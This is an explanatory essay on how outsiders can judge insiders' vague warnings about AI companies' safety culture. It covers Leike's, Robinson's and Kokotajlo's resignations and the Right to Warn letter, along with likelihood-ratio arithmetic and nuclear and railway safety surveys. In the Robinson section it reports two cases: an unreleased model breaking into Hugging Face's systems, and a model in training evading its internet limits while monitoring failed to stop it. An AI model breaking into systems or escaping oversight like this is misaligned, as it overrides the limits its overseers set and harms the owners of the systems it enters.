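# How insiders can make concerns about safety culture, priorities and haste credible to outsiders

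## What a diffuse safety concern is and why outsiders discount it

A diffuse safety concern is a belief that an organization is unsafe because of its culture, priorities or processes, when no single finding or event proves it. People in hazardous industries have long held such beliefs about their employers, and in the last few years a number of AI company employees have voiced them in public, usually when leaving. These insiders hope to persuade outsiders such as regulators, journalists and citizens, who lack their direct knowledge of how the organization works. An insider may be right and still have little to offer an outsider beyond a general account of what the place is like.

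An incident, a damning document or an alleged breach of law is easier to prove than a diffuse safety concern. An incident, in which harm occurred or a safeguard visibly failed, leaves logs, victims and dates. A journalist can authenticate and print a single damning document, such as a memo telling engineers to skip a test. A court can compare allegedly illegal conduct with the statute, though a company may obey every law and still be unsafe, especially where few laws apply.

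A policy disagreement is different again, because both sides accept the facts and differ over what to do. Tech Brew (2026) reported two resignations from one week in February 2026 that show the contrast. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left because she disagreed with the company's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, and nobody had to take her word that the advertising existed. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, raised a diffuse concern. He posted a two-page letter with footnotes, in which he described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" but did not say who applied the pressure or what anyone set aside.

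### Culture, priorities and haste

Sharma's letter expresses a concern about safety culture, the shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives safety. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving but wrote of repeatedly seeing how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". That is a claim about people's habits, and these show mainly in what they do and say at work, which outsiders rarely see.

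Concerns about priorities are about how a company divides its money, people and computing power. The best-known one at an AI company dates from May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend). In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), Leike said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that a long dispute with the leadership over the company's core priorities had reached a breaking point. Leike had jointly led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than today's. OpenAI had publicly pledged a fifth of its computing resources to the team, but Lawfare recounted that Leike described it as "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately after its two leaders left.

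Unusually, that concern could be checked against a public promise with a number in it. An outsider with access to the allocation records could have seen whether the team got the fifth it was promised. Without those records, people read Leike's statement in opposite ways, and his words fit either reading. Lawfare's explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* instead saw signs of an "us vs. them" split that can develop between a separate safety team and the rest of a firm.

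The remaining kind of concern is about rushed processes, in which staff do safety work too fast or too late to do it well. This should be the easiest kind to document, because test reports and launch decisions have dates. It is also central to the most fully argued recent case.

### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its preparedness framework (its policy for handling severe risks from its models) and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) described his job as leading transparency work on the safety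 team. Robinson, who is not a programmer, had to find out from the technical teams what a model could do and what might go wrong with it, then write that up for the public, so he had seen a good deal of how launches went.

Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch's report, quoted his objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". A method that finds faults by letting them happen will keep producing them. As the systems grow more capable, each fault can do more damage, and at some point one may leave nobody able to correct it. Robinson cited Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*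 (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, Christiano had written that the rapid acceleration of AI carried a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If so, Robinson concluded, companies have to get things nearly right the first time, and should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning.

A defender of iterative deployment could accept the first step, since the method relies on learning from small failures. The main question is whether failures will stay small enough to learn from, and what happens inside one company is only part of what bears on that.

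Robinson also made observations that only an insider could make. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. This is probably the most checkable claim in the essay, because hiring records would confirm or refute it, although the colleagues he met are a small sample of a large company. To explain why he had not stayed to fix things, he wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes".

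Robinson's essay mixes a diffuse concern with specific incidents and a policy disagreement. During the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. OpenAI then tightened its security. By 爱范儿's account, a model in training later got around its limits on internet access anyway, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down as designed. These events prove that safeguards failed, but not why. A broken culture would explain the failures, but so would the difficulty of containing a new kind of software. Anthropic, which has a different history and leadership, admitted that a configuration error had switched off some of its own protections. Evidence that managers had ignored earlier security warnings from staff would tie OpenAI's failures to culture much more firmly.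 Robinson also thinks OpenAI should stop iterative deployment, which it practises openly. Apart from the incidents and this policy dispute, his remaining concern is the diffuse one, that people he calls smart and hard-working are showing too much haste and too little humility.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models do not outgrow its ability to manage and secure them, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Pusateri also listed work in progress, including stronger security in research and testing environments, more use of outside evaluators, and monitoring that would catch worrying behaviour earlier in training. Pusateri answered the charge of haste in general terms and did not address the point about staffing, and the statement is about as hard for outsiders to check as the essay.

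OpenAI's actions that week are better evidence for its side. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company had just shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal safety tests. Holding back a nearly finished product costs money and gives rivals time, so it is harder to do for show than issuing a statement. A company that cared only about speed would have been tempted to explain the test results away.

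Still, the shelving settles little about culture. It shows that the last check before release could stop a launch in the autumn of 2026, after a summer of embarrassing incidents and with the press watching. Robinson complained about the pace of everything before that check, and his account is compatible with a model's makers rejecting it only once a launch was planned.

### How far a piece of evidence should move an outsider

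The likelihood ratio is a way to put a number on this sort of weighing. It states how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the concern is true than if it is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{concern true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{concern false})}$$

An outsider starts with some odds that the concern is true and multiplies them by the ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

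Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company employs 200 people on safety. Each has a 1 percent chance of quitting and publicly denouncing the company in a given year if it is careful, and a 3 percent chance if it is careless. An outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the company is careless, then hears that at least one person has quit and denounced it. The probability of this is 87 percent if the company is careful and almost 100 percent if it is careless. Since the second probability is only about 1.15 times the first, the outsider's estimate should rise from 20 percent to about 22 percent. If the outsider instead learns that exactly six people did so, the estimate should rise to about 78 percent, because that count is about 14 times as probable at a careless company.

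The second calculation holds only if the six people decided to leave independently. If six friends from one team leave together after a quarrel, their departures are closer to one piece of evidence than six. The example also leaves out what the six people said, and a specific, checkable statement can be much stronger evidence than the number of people who left.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra should have a ratio below 1, because careful companies presumably hold back failing models more often than careless ones do. How far below 1 depends on how likely a careless company is to shelve a failing model under public scrutiny, and reasonable people will disagree about that likelihood.

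### The reasons for discounting

Most of the reasons outsiders give for discounting a resignation letter are reasons to think its likelihood ratio is close to 1. One, already used in the arithmetic above, is that every large firm has unhappy staff. Some of them will blame the firm's values when the real cause was a bad manager or a lost argument over resources, and at a company whose product frightens people, it is natural to phrase a complaint in terms of safety. This is a good reason to give little weight to the mere fact that somebody left angry, but it is weaker when the person held a rare position, as the overseer of a dozen safety reports did.

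Outsiders may also discount a concern because of the speaker's motive, since someone with a grievance or something to sell might make the accusation whether or not it was true. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, and added that the decision to speak was his alone. 爱范儿 collected online reactions, many of them scornful. One commenter wanted a rule that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience must disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have cashed out. Others were tired of the genre, which seemed to have a new example every two weeks, and a few suspected guerrilla marketing for OpenAI's stock market listing. A defender answered that in America people without money do not dare to speak, and that being able to afford to speak does not make a statement false. That seems right, and a former employee who still holds shares also has a financial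 reason to stay quiet, because criticizing the company could lower their value.

Some outsiders look at the speaker's history instead. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Josh Marshall was inclined to trust Robinson because he had joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both the grand promises and the predictions of doom, and had changed his mind about the predictions of doom while there. But Marshall wondered whether anyone could spend three years at a company without adopting its assumptions.

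Vagueness is a more serious problem, and the speaker's good character doesn't fix it. "The culture is broken" might mean that staff falsify test results or that meetings are too short, so a regulator would not know what to inspect. But a vague description is sometimes accurate, because the insider noticed many small problems, none serious enough to report on its own.

A vague claim is also hard to refute. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, a critic could have called it haste. OpenAI held the model back, and a critic can call that a near miss. But the two decisions can't both be evidence for the concern. If a careless company is more likely than a careful one to release a model, it is less likely to hold the model back, so holding it back must count in the company's favour. An insider who said beforehand what a careful company would do next would be easier to believe, because they would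 risk being wrong. A company's assurance that it is always improving is equally hard to refute.

Finally, the records that would settle many of these arguments, such as test logs, launch calendars and internal messages, are confidential, and employees who take them out may lose their jobs or be sued. The day before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI, which said they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, objected that everything depended on what kind of information it was, and OpenAI had not said. Current and former AI employees had protested this kind of secrecy in the 2024 Right to Warn letter. Outsiders may reasonably refuse to accept claims about records they can't see. But an honest insider at a careless company and a mistaken insider at a careful one would both lack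 documents to show, so the absence of documents is barely evidence either way.

Three professions have dealt with this problem for decades, each with its own standard of proof. Safety-culture assessors, who work mostly in nuclear power and similar industries, use surveys, interviews, observation and records to judge an organization's habits before anything goes wrong. Researchers on organizational accidents trace disasters back to latent conditions, which are weaknesses that earlier decisions created but that did no harm until other failures combined with them. Auditors compare what an organization does with a criterion (a rule, standard or promise) and can report that a safeguard may fail even if it never has.

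## What insiders' testimony is worth

Before an assessor, investigator or auditor arrives, outsiders usually have only what insiders tell them. Four properties of a statement determine most of its value. Access is how well placed the speaker was to see the thing described. Specificity is how much of the statement somebody else could check. Independence is how far the speaker's sources and likely mistakes differ from those of other speakers. Personal risk is what the speaker expected to lose by speaking. Public warnings from AI companies are often strong in some of these respects and weak in others.

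Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had unusually good access, as David Robinson did at OpenAI. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, so he could compare the two rivals from inside. Coxon wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, and were "gambling with our lives". The remarks Huamani quoted are about the race as a whole, so outsiders could not use a log or launch calendar to confirm or refute them.

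Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, made a much more specific claim, though he had weaker access to the facts. In a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished, he said Microsoft began quietly testing a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models, and Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests. Microsoft's spokesperson replied at the time that the Indian tests had not used an OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

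Those two accounts can't both be true, and server logs and the board's minutes would show which one is. Since Kokotajlo heard about the missing approval secondhand, an investigator would also want to find the person who told him. Even if the records confirmed his account, they would prove only one lapse. An investigator would need the board's whole record to support his broader complaint that the safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

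### Independence

Suppose an outsider puts the odds that a company is unsafe at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. Three insiders then make statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the statements are independent, the outsider multiplies by 2 three times:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = \frac{2}{1}$$

The odds are now 2 to 1 that the company is unsafe, or 67 percent. But if all three speakers are repeating what they heard at one meeting, the outsider has a single piece of evidence and should multiply only once:

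$$\frac{1}{4} \times 2 = \frac{1}{2}$$

That leaves the odds that the company is unsafe at 1 to 2, a probability of 33 percent, so it is still probably safe. If two speakers attended the meeting and the third saw something else, the odds are even.

Statements are independent in this sense if, once an outsider knows whether the concern is true, hearing one statement doesn't help predict the others. Close friends can give independent statements if each reports a different event, but strangers who have all read the same leaked memo can't.

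The departures from OpenAI in 2024 show how hard independence is to judge. Fortune (2024) reported in August that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do whatever a human can). Kokotajlo told the magazine that nobody had coordinated this and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Starting from odds of 1 to 4, an outsider who treated the 14 departures as independent statements with a ratio of 2 each would reach odds of about 4,000 to 1, which is more confidence than the loss of half a department can justify.

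People can influence one another without coordinating. The researchers worked on related problems at the same company and saw one another leave. According to the NZ Herald, the exits of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team, spurred other former employees to speak out. Some of those who did had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about catastrophe from AI, and people with a shared outlook are likely to interpret an ambiguous decision the same way. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. They knew the company first-hand, but they were responding to his post, so their agreement is worth less than if they had raised the same points unprompted.

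An outsider can partly address this by questioning people separately and asking what each of them saw before asking what they concluded. It also helps to find people who, if they are wrong, would be wrong for different reasons. If a safety researcher remembers a cancelled test, the same memory from a product engineer with no particular fear of AI adds more than it would from a second safety researcher.

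### Who speaks and who stays silent

Outsiders hear only from the employees who choose to speak, and a count of them is hard to interpret without knowing how many would speak at a sound company. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, of whom 0.1 percent speak out in a given year if it is sound and 0.2 percent if it is unsound. On average, that makes three speakers at a sound company and six at an unsound one. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when many people each have a small, separate chance of doing something. For a count of $k$, the likelihood ratio simplifies to:

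$$\frac{P(k \mid \text{unsound})}{P(k \mid \text{sound})} = \frac{6^k e^{-6}}{3^k e^{-3}} = 2^k e^{-3}$$

Six speakers give a ratio of about 3.2 in favour of "unsound". Three speakers give about 0.4, which favours "sound" by a factor of about 2.5. The evidence favours "unsound" only when there are five or more speakers. On these invented numbers, three employees denouncing their employer should slightly reassure the reader, even though they would look bad in a newspaper.

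If people at the unsound company are afraid, and fear halves the number who speak, both companies produce three speakers on average. The ratio is then 1 whatever the count, and an outsider learns nothing from the count. If fear cuts the number to a quarter, the unsound company averages only 1.5 speakers. Six speakers would then favour "sound" by about 14 to 1, because such a frightened workplace would hardly ever produce six. Without knowing how afraid people are, an outsider can't be sure whether the count favours "sound" or "unsound".

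Uncertainty about fear weakens the argument from silence most. If fear keeps nobody quiet, a year in which nobody speaks favours "sound" by a factor of 20. If the outsider thinks it equally likely that fear halves speech at an unsound company or has no effect there, that factor drops to about 1.9. The evidence from six speakers weakens less, from a factor of 3.2 to 2.1.

OpenAI's former exit agreement gave its staff a strong reason to stay silent. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, wrote that it forbade former employees to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity (shares they had already earned), probably worth millions of dollars. After Piper's report in May 2024, OpenAI told CNBC that it had never taken anyone's vested equity and never would. Quartz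 reported that the company also promised to drop the non-disparagement clauses and release most former employees from them.

Removing the clause did not lead everyone to criticize openly. *OpenAI #8*, by the AI commentator thezvi, reproduces the account of Jeremy Schlatter, who received a release but kept quiet about it at first because he thought he was still barred from mentioning that the agreement had existed. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and now worked at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did not recall financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She thought three other things did more to keep AI researchers from criticizing the companies. One was confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person saw internally. Companies could also make life harder for critics informally, for instance by collaborating less eagerly or treating their friends worse. And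 many researchers wanted to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Researchers could have that last reason for staying quiet even at a sound company, so their silence doesn't always indicate fear.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Their firing may have changed how willing people there are to speak. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three accused the company of firing them on pretexts, as punishment for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that the researchers also argued their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. They could be right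 about that even if OpenAI is right about why it fired them, since colleagues who can't see the evidence may become more careful either way. If OpenAI staff raise few concerns in a year after October 2026, that would therefore be weaker evidence that they are content than it would have been before.

Selection affects praise too. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the vast majority of employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that his return meant their equity would be worth millions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who did not sign, later said there had been pressure to sign. With so much to gain, many people would have signed whatever they thought of the company's safety. A confidential survey of all staff avoids some of these problems.

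### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten other current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Their endorsement added expertise about the risks of AI but no inside knowledge of how the companies behave.

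The signatories wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Employees could alert the public, but confidentiality agreements prevented them, and ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity while many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

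- to neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish it through people's vested benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

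Platformer complained that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. It found only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article, the one about Bing. It also thought that such letters failed to connect general alarm to particular products and decisions, and that they contained surprisingly little about what safe development would look like.

Platformer itself suggested that the signatories were not allowed to say more, which answers part of its criticism. OpenAI had promised by then to drop the non-disparagement clauses, but confidentiality obligations remained, and according to Barnes these covered any criticism based on what insiders had observed at the company. As with missing documents, the missing details should count neither for nor against the signatories. But they could have described in general terms how a careful company would test and release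 a model without breaching confidentiality, so Platformer's last complaint is still fair.

The number of signatures is also a poor guide to how many people had seen something alarming. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously been at Anthropic, said he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at either company. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn public trust. His signature supports the four principles and shouldn't be counted as an accusation. The six anonymous signatures are hard to use because readers can't tell what the signers worked on or whether they were on the same team.

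The fourth demand, about confidential information, was the most contentious. thezvi collected the main reactions, including one from Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, who thought the policy would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. That overstates the demand, because the signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate internal and regulatory process, once one existed. Hilton defended the demand by arguing that the public has no good way to tell whether a company is keeping its voluntary safety commitments. A team carrying out OpenAI's preparedness framework, for example, might get too little time and have nobody to tell except the company. thezvi supported the first three demands but thought the fourth would do more harm than good.

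Achiam also predicted that product staff would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers might talk about the meetings later. If so, those most willing to speak would gradually end up with the least to report. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, based on her own experience. Colleagues had asked for her views on launches even though they knew she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But she was describing internal objections, which threaten colleagues much less than disclosure to outsiders.

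The letter was therefore weak evidence about danger. Its evidence about secrecy was much stronger, because Piper had seen the exit agreement and OpenAI had already conceded that the clauses should be removed.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

It would help to know how often insiders who raise an alarm are right. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, assembled one of the few detailed datasets on whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries.

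Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of these whistleblowers. The lower figure counts none of the unclear cases as retaliation, and the upper figure counts them all. Harassment was the most common form (27 to 37 percent), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30 percent), and at least four people received death threats. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organization, but at least 83 percent made their last report to an outsider. Beri and Baker noted that an earlier study of British whistleblowers found the same shift toward outsiders without relying on famous cases, which makes this pattern more trustworthy than most of the others.

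The dataset can't show how often whistleblowers are right, and its compilers don't use it that way. They acknowledge that it contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. Suppose that either 900 or 100 of 1,000 whistleblowers are right. If someone draws 30 names from a list of only those who were right, all 30 will have been right in either case, so the draw gives no evidence about which case is true (its likelihood ratio is 1).

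Fame may also distort the retaliation figure. A dismissal or a death threat makes a better story, which would raise the figure, but retaliation that frightens people into giving up keeps their cases off the lists, which would lower it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's award rate is just as unsuitable as a measure of whistleblowers' accuracy, though it makes them look far less reliable. According to Beri and Baker, the commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and only 47 people received awards, or one for about every 530 tips. The commission pays an award only when a tip leads to a sanction, and a tip may be true but trivial, or true but impossible to prove. To estimate how often insiders are right, a researcher would need every tip that one office received and the findings from investigating each one.

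### Whether costly speech is more credible

Many people give more weight to a warning when the speaker sacrificed something to give it, reasoning that few would give up income for a claim they thought was false. The usual example is Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit paperwork when he believed this would cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, which he described as the vast majority of his net worth. OpenAI later restored the equity, but that does not weaken the argument, because the evidence of his sincerity is the loss he expected when he decided.

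The personal sacrifice involved in speaking out makes testimony more credible only if it deters a larger share of false accusations than of true ones. Suppose that, if speaking out required no sacrifice, 12 of every 1,000 employees at an unsound company would do it, nine sincerely and three for private advantage. At a sound company six would, three of them sincere but mistaken and three for advantage. An employee is then twice as likely to speak out at the unsound company, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Now suppose the sacrifice is so great that all the opportunists stay quiet and only a third of the sincere employees speak out. Three people speak out at the unsound company and one at the sound company, and the ratio rises to 3.

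Testimony can't become more credible than this, however much speakers stand to lose, as long as mistaken critics are as brave as correct ones. The risk deters people who are insincere, but not those who are honestly mistaken. It also reduces the number of speakers at the unsound company from 12 to three. An employer who threatens critics therefore doesn't help the public, even though the critics who still speak are slightly more believable.

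Insiders with diffuse concerns may well be honestly mistaken, because such concerns depend so much on judgement. According to the NZ Herald, Kokotajlo saw a 50 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2027 and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Someone with those beliefs might call almost any company building such systems reckless, even one that was careful by industry standards. But Kokotajlo joined OpenAI hoping it would invest much more in safety as its systems improved, and he left when he concluded that it would not. General pessimism does not fully explain that change of mind, though he had also come to expect AGI decades sooner than he once predicted, which would have made the same conduct look worse to him.

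Leaving can bring rewards as well as losses, and credibility depends on the balance between them. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with him. An audience that size is valuable to anyone who wants to influence policy, whether or not they are right. Beri and Baker found that whistleblowing helped the careers of 17 to 30 percent of their sample and harmed 43 to 57 percent, though their example of a gain, Erin Brockovich, never worked for the company she exposed. Only one person in the sample was clearly seeking status, but the evidence was unclear for ten others.

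Outsiders also tend to dismiss people with a grudge. The famous cases, despite the way they were chosen, show that such people can be right. At least a third of these successful whistleblowers appeared to hold a grudge, and at least 87 percent appeared to have moral motives, so some must have had both. A grudge is a reason to look for corroboration.

The best protection against hindsight and the lure of an audience is a record the speaker made before either could have had any effect. According to thezvi's summary of his account, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was inadequate, and sent it to the board after a major security incident. He said that HR gave him an official warning for this, and that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's main stated reason for firing him was that he had leaked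 information. An investigator could check the memo's date, compare its contents with what went wrong in the incident, and ask for the written warning, without first deciding whether Aschenbrenner was disinterested.

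## Measuring safety culture, and how well the measurements predict trouble

A confidential survey reaches employees who would never sign an open letter, and everyone gets the same questions. Nuclear plants, railways and oil companies have run such surveys for decades, and researchers have compared some of the results with how the surveyed sites later performed.

### Culture and climate

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed the Chernobyl disaster and concluded that nuclear plants needed a safety culture as well as good formal procedures. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American investigators had likewise blamed management more than hardware for the weaknesses in reactor safety. The advisory group first defined the term in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as the characteristics and attitudes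 that ensure safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". It conceded that attitudes are intangible, but argued that they leave tangible signs an assessor can check. It predicted that everyone in the industry would reply "this is what we do already", so it added a long appendix of questions for organizations to ask themselves.

The most widely used theory of organizational culture comes from the psychologist Edgar Schein. He defined culture, roughly, as a set of basic assumptions that a group learned while solving its problems and now teaches new members as the correct way to think (quoted in Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*). Schein separated these assumptions from the values an organization professes and from its artifacts, which are the behaviour, rules and practices that a visitor can observe.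 In a passage reproduced in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, he advised looking for conflicts between the artifacts and the professed values, then finding out what drives the behaviour. For example, if a company's policy puts safety first but the company promotes only managers who meet their deadlines, staff will learn from the promotions that deadlines matter more.

Culture in this sense consists largely of unwritten rules, which outsiders find hard to grasp, as Antonsen, Nilsen and Almklov (2017) note in *Regulating the Intangible*. Safety climate is what employees say about safety priorities when surveyed at a given moment. A survey therefore measures climate directly and culture only by inference. Many researchers still call their survey scores "safety culture", including Morrow and colleagues, although they point out that a survey is only one indicator of it.

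### How an assessment works

An assessor usually begins with a survey. Staff rate their agreement with statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", and the assessor averages the answers by topic and by site. In interviews, the assessor can then ask for examples and follow up contradictions. *Safety Culture*, J. N. Sorensen's 2002 review for an advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidelines for observing a plant and checking its records. Assessors walk through the plant to see how alert the control-room staff are, whether people use protective equipment and how tidy the place is. They also read logbooks, maintenance records and job descriptions.

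Checking a claim by several methods (triangulation) helps only if the methods are likely to go wrong in different ways. Frightened staff may give reassuring answers in both a survey and an interview, but their fear won't change the date on a maintenance record.

An assessment of Norway's National Rail Administration shows how much a second method can change the result. The consultancy DNV surveyed the organization in 2010, and the 74 percent of staff who replied gave it high marks for reporting problems (Rolfsen, 2012, *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*). Across this assessment and a follow-up in 2011, DNV also held more than 200 interviews of about 70 minutes each. In the interviews, employees said they reported faulty equipment but not their own or their colleagues' mistakes, because they thought it wrong to report a colleague and feared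 the consequences. Someone who read only the survey would have concluded that the railway was learning from its errors.

As the team was finishing its first interviews, empty freight cars rolled out of a yard in Oslo and into the harbour, killing three people. Rolfsen saw the accident as an example of what happens when an organization stops worrying about what could go wrong next. DNV delivered its report a few months later, in August 2010, so the accident may have influenced its conclusions, although Rolfsen wrote that the team had suspected complacency from very early. Rolfsen worked for DNV, which had reason to recommend interviews that it could sell. But he also exposed the limits of DNV's own survey, which makes his criticism easier to believe.

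Sorensen found that the IAEA's advisers had supplied 143 questions for assessing safety culture, and that its guidelines added about 300 more, without any rule for combining the answers into an overall judgement. Two competent assessors could therefore agree on every observation and still disagree about whether the culture was acceptable. An outsider who receives such a judgement should ask what findings would have led the assessor to the opposite one.

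### Four assumptions behind a survey score

An outsider who treats a low safety culture score as a warning of accidents assumes that staff perceive the organization's real priorities accurately and report them honestly. The outsider also assumes that the scores track those priorities rather than something else, such as morale, and that the priorities affect the risk of an accident.

Staff know their own work well, but they may know little about decisions made elsewhere, and they can share a mistaken belief. One Norwegian railway employee, asked whether the organization was safe, replied that with so many rules and procedures it had to be. Staff can also be gloomier about safety than other evidence suggests. In the 2017 *RNNP* survey by Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, workers' ratings of safety culture worsened while the indicators for major accidents improved. The regulator sent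 researchers to interview staff, and more staff than before worried that recent changes had unintentionally increased risk. They may have noticed a problem before it showed in the indicators, or they may simply have disliked the changes. Serious injuries had risen, so their unease had some basis.

Survey answers can mislead even when staff aren't afraid to be honest. Rolfsen found that railway managers gave high marks on questions containing the word "safety", and lower, more varied marks on questions about safety management that left the word out. When DNV asked why, a typical reply was that the word set off an "organisational reflex" and that people thought harder about the other questions. Morrow and colleagues had a similar problem with statements like "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Staff at American nuclear plants gave these an average of 6.54 out of 7, and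 the answers had little connection with how their plants performed. Almost anyone, at a good plant or a bad one, would agree with such a statement. A question about what happened the last time a test overran its deadline would be harder to answer by reflex.

A score can also reflect things other than safety priorities. The nuclear survey covered nine topics, but people who rated their plant highly on one tended to rate it highly on most of the others. Ratings of management's commitment to safety and of the quality of decision-making had a correlation of .93, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Perhaps good management improves everything at once, or perhaps staff answer most questions from one overall impression of their employer. A contented employee at a plant that is careless about safety might still agree with one of the survey's statements, that a supervisor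 is usually available to help.

The assumption that priorities affect accidents has the most research behind it. Sorensen complained in 2002 that the IAEA's advisers had taken the link for granted. Between 2006 and 2010, Clarke, Christian and colleagues, and Beus and colleagues each published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. As Morrow and colleagues summarize them, organizations with better survey scores had fewer accidents and injuries, with average correlations between −.22 and −.39. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, roughly 5 to 15 percent. The correlations with safe behaviour were larger, from .43 to .61, but employees reported that behaviour themselves. Employees who want to please their employer may exaggerate on both sets of questions, which would inflate the correlations.

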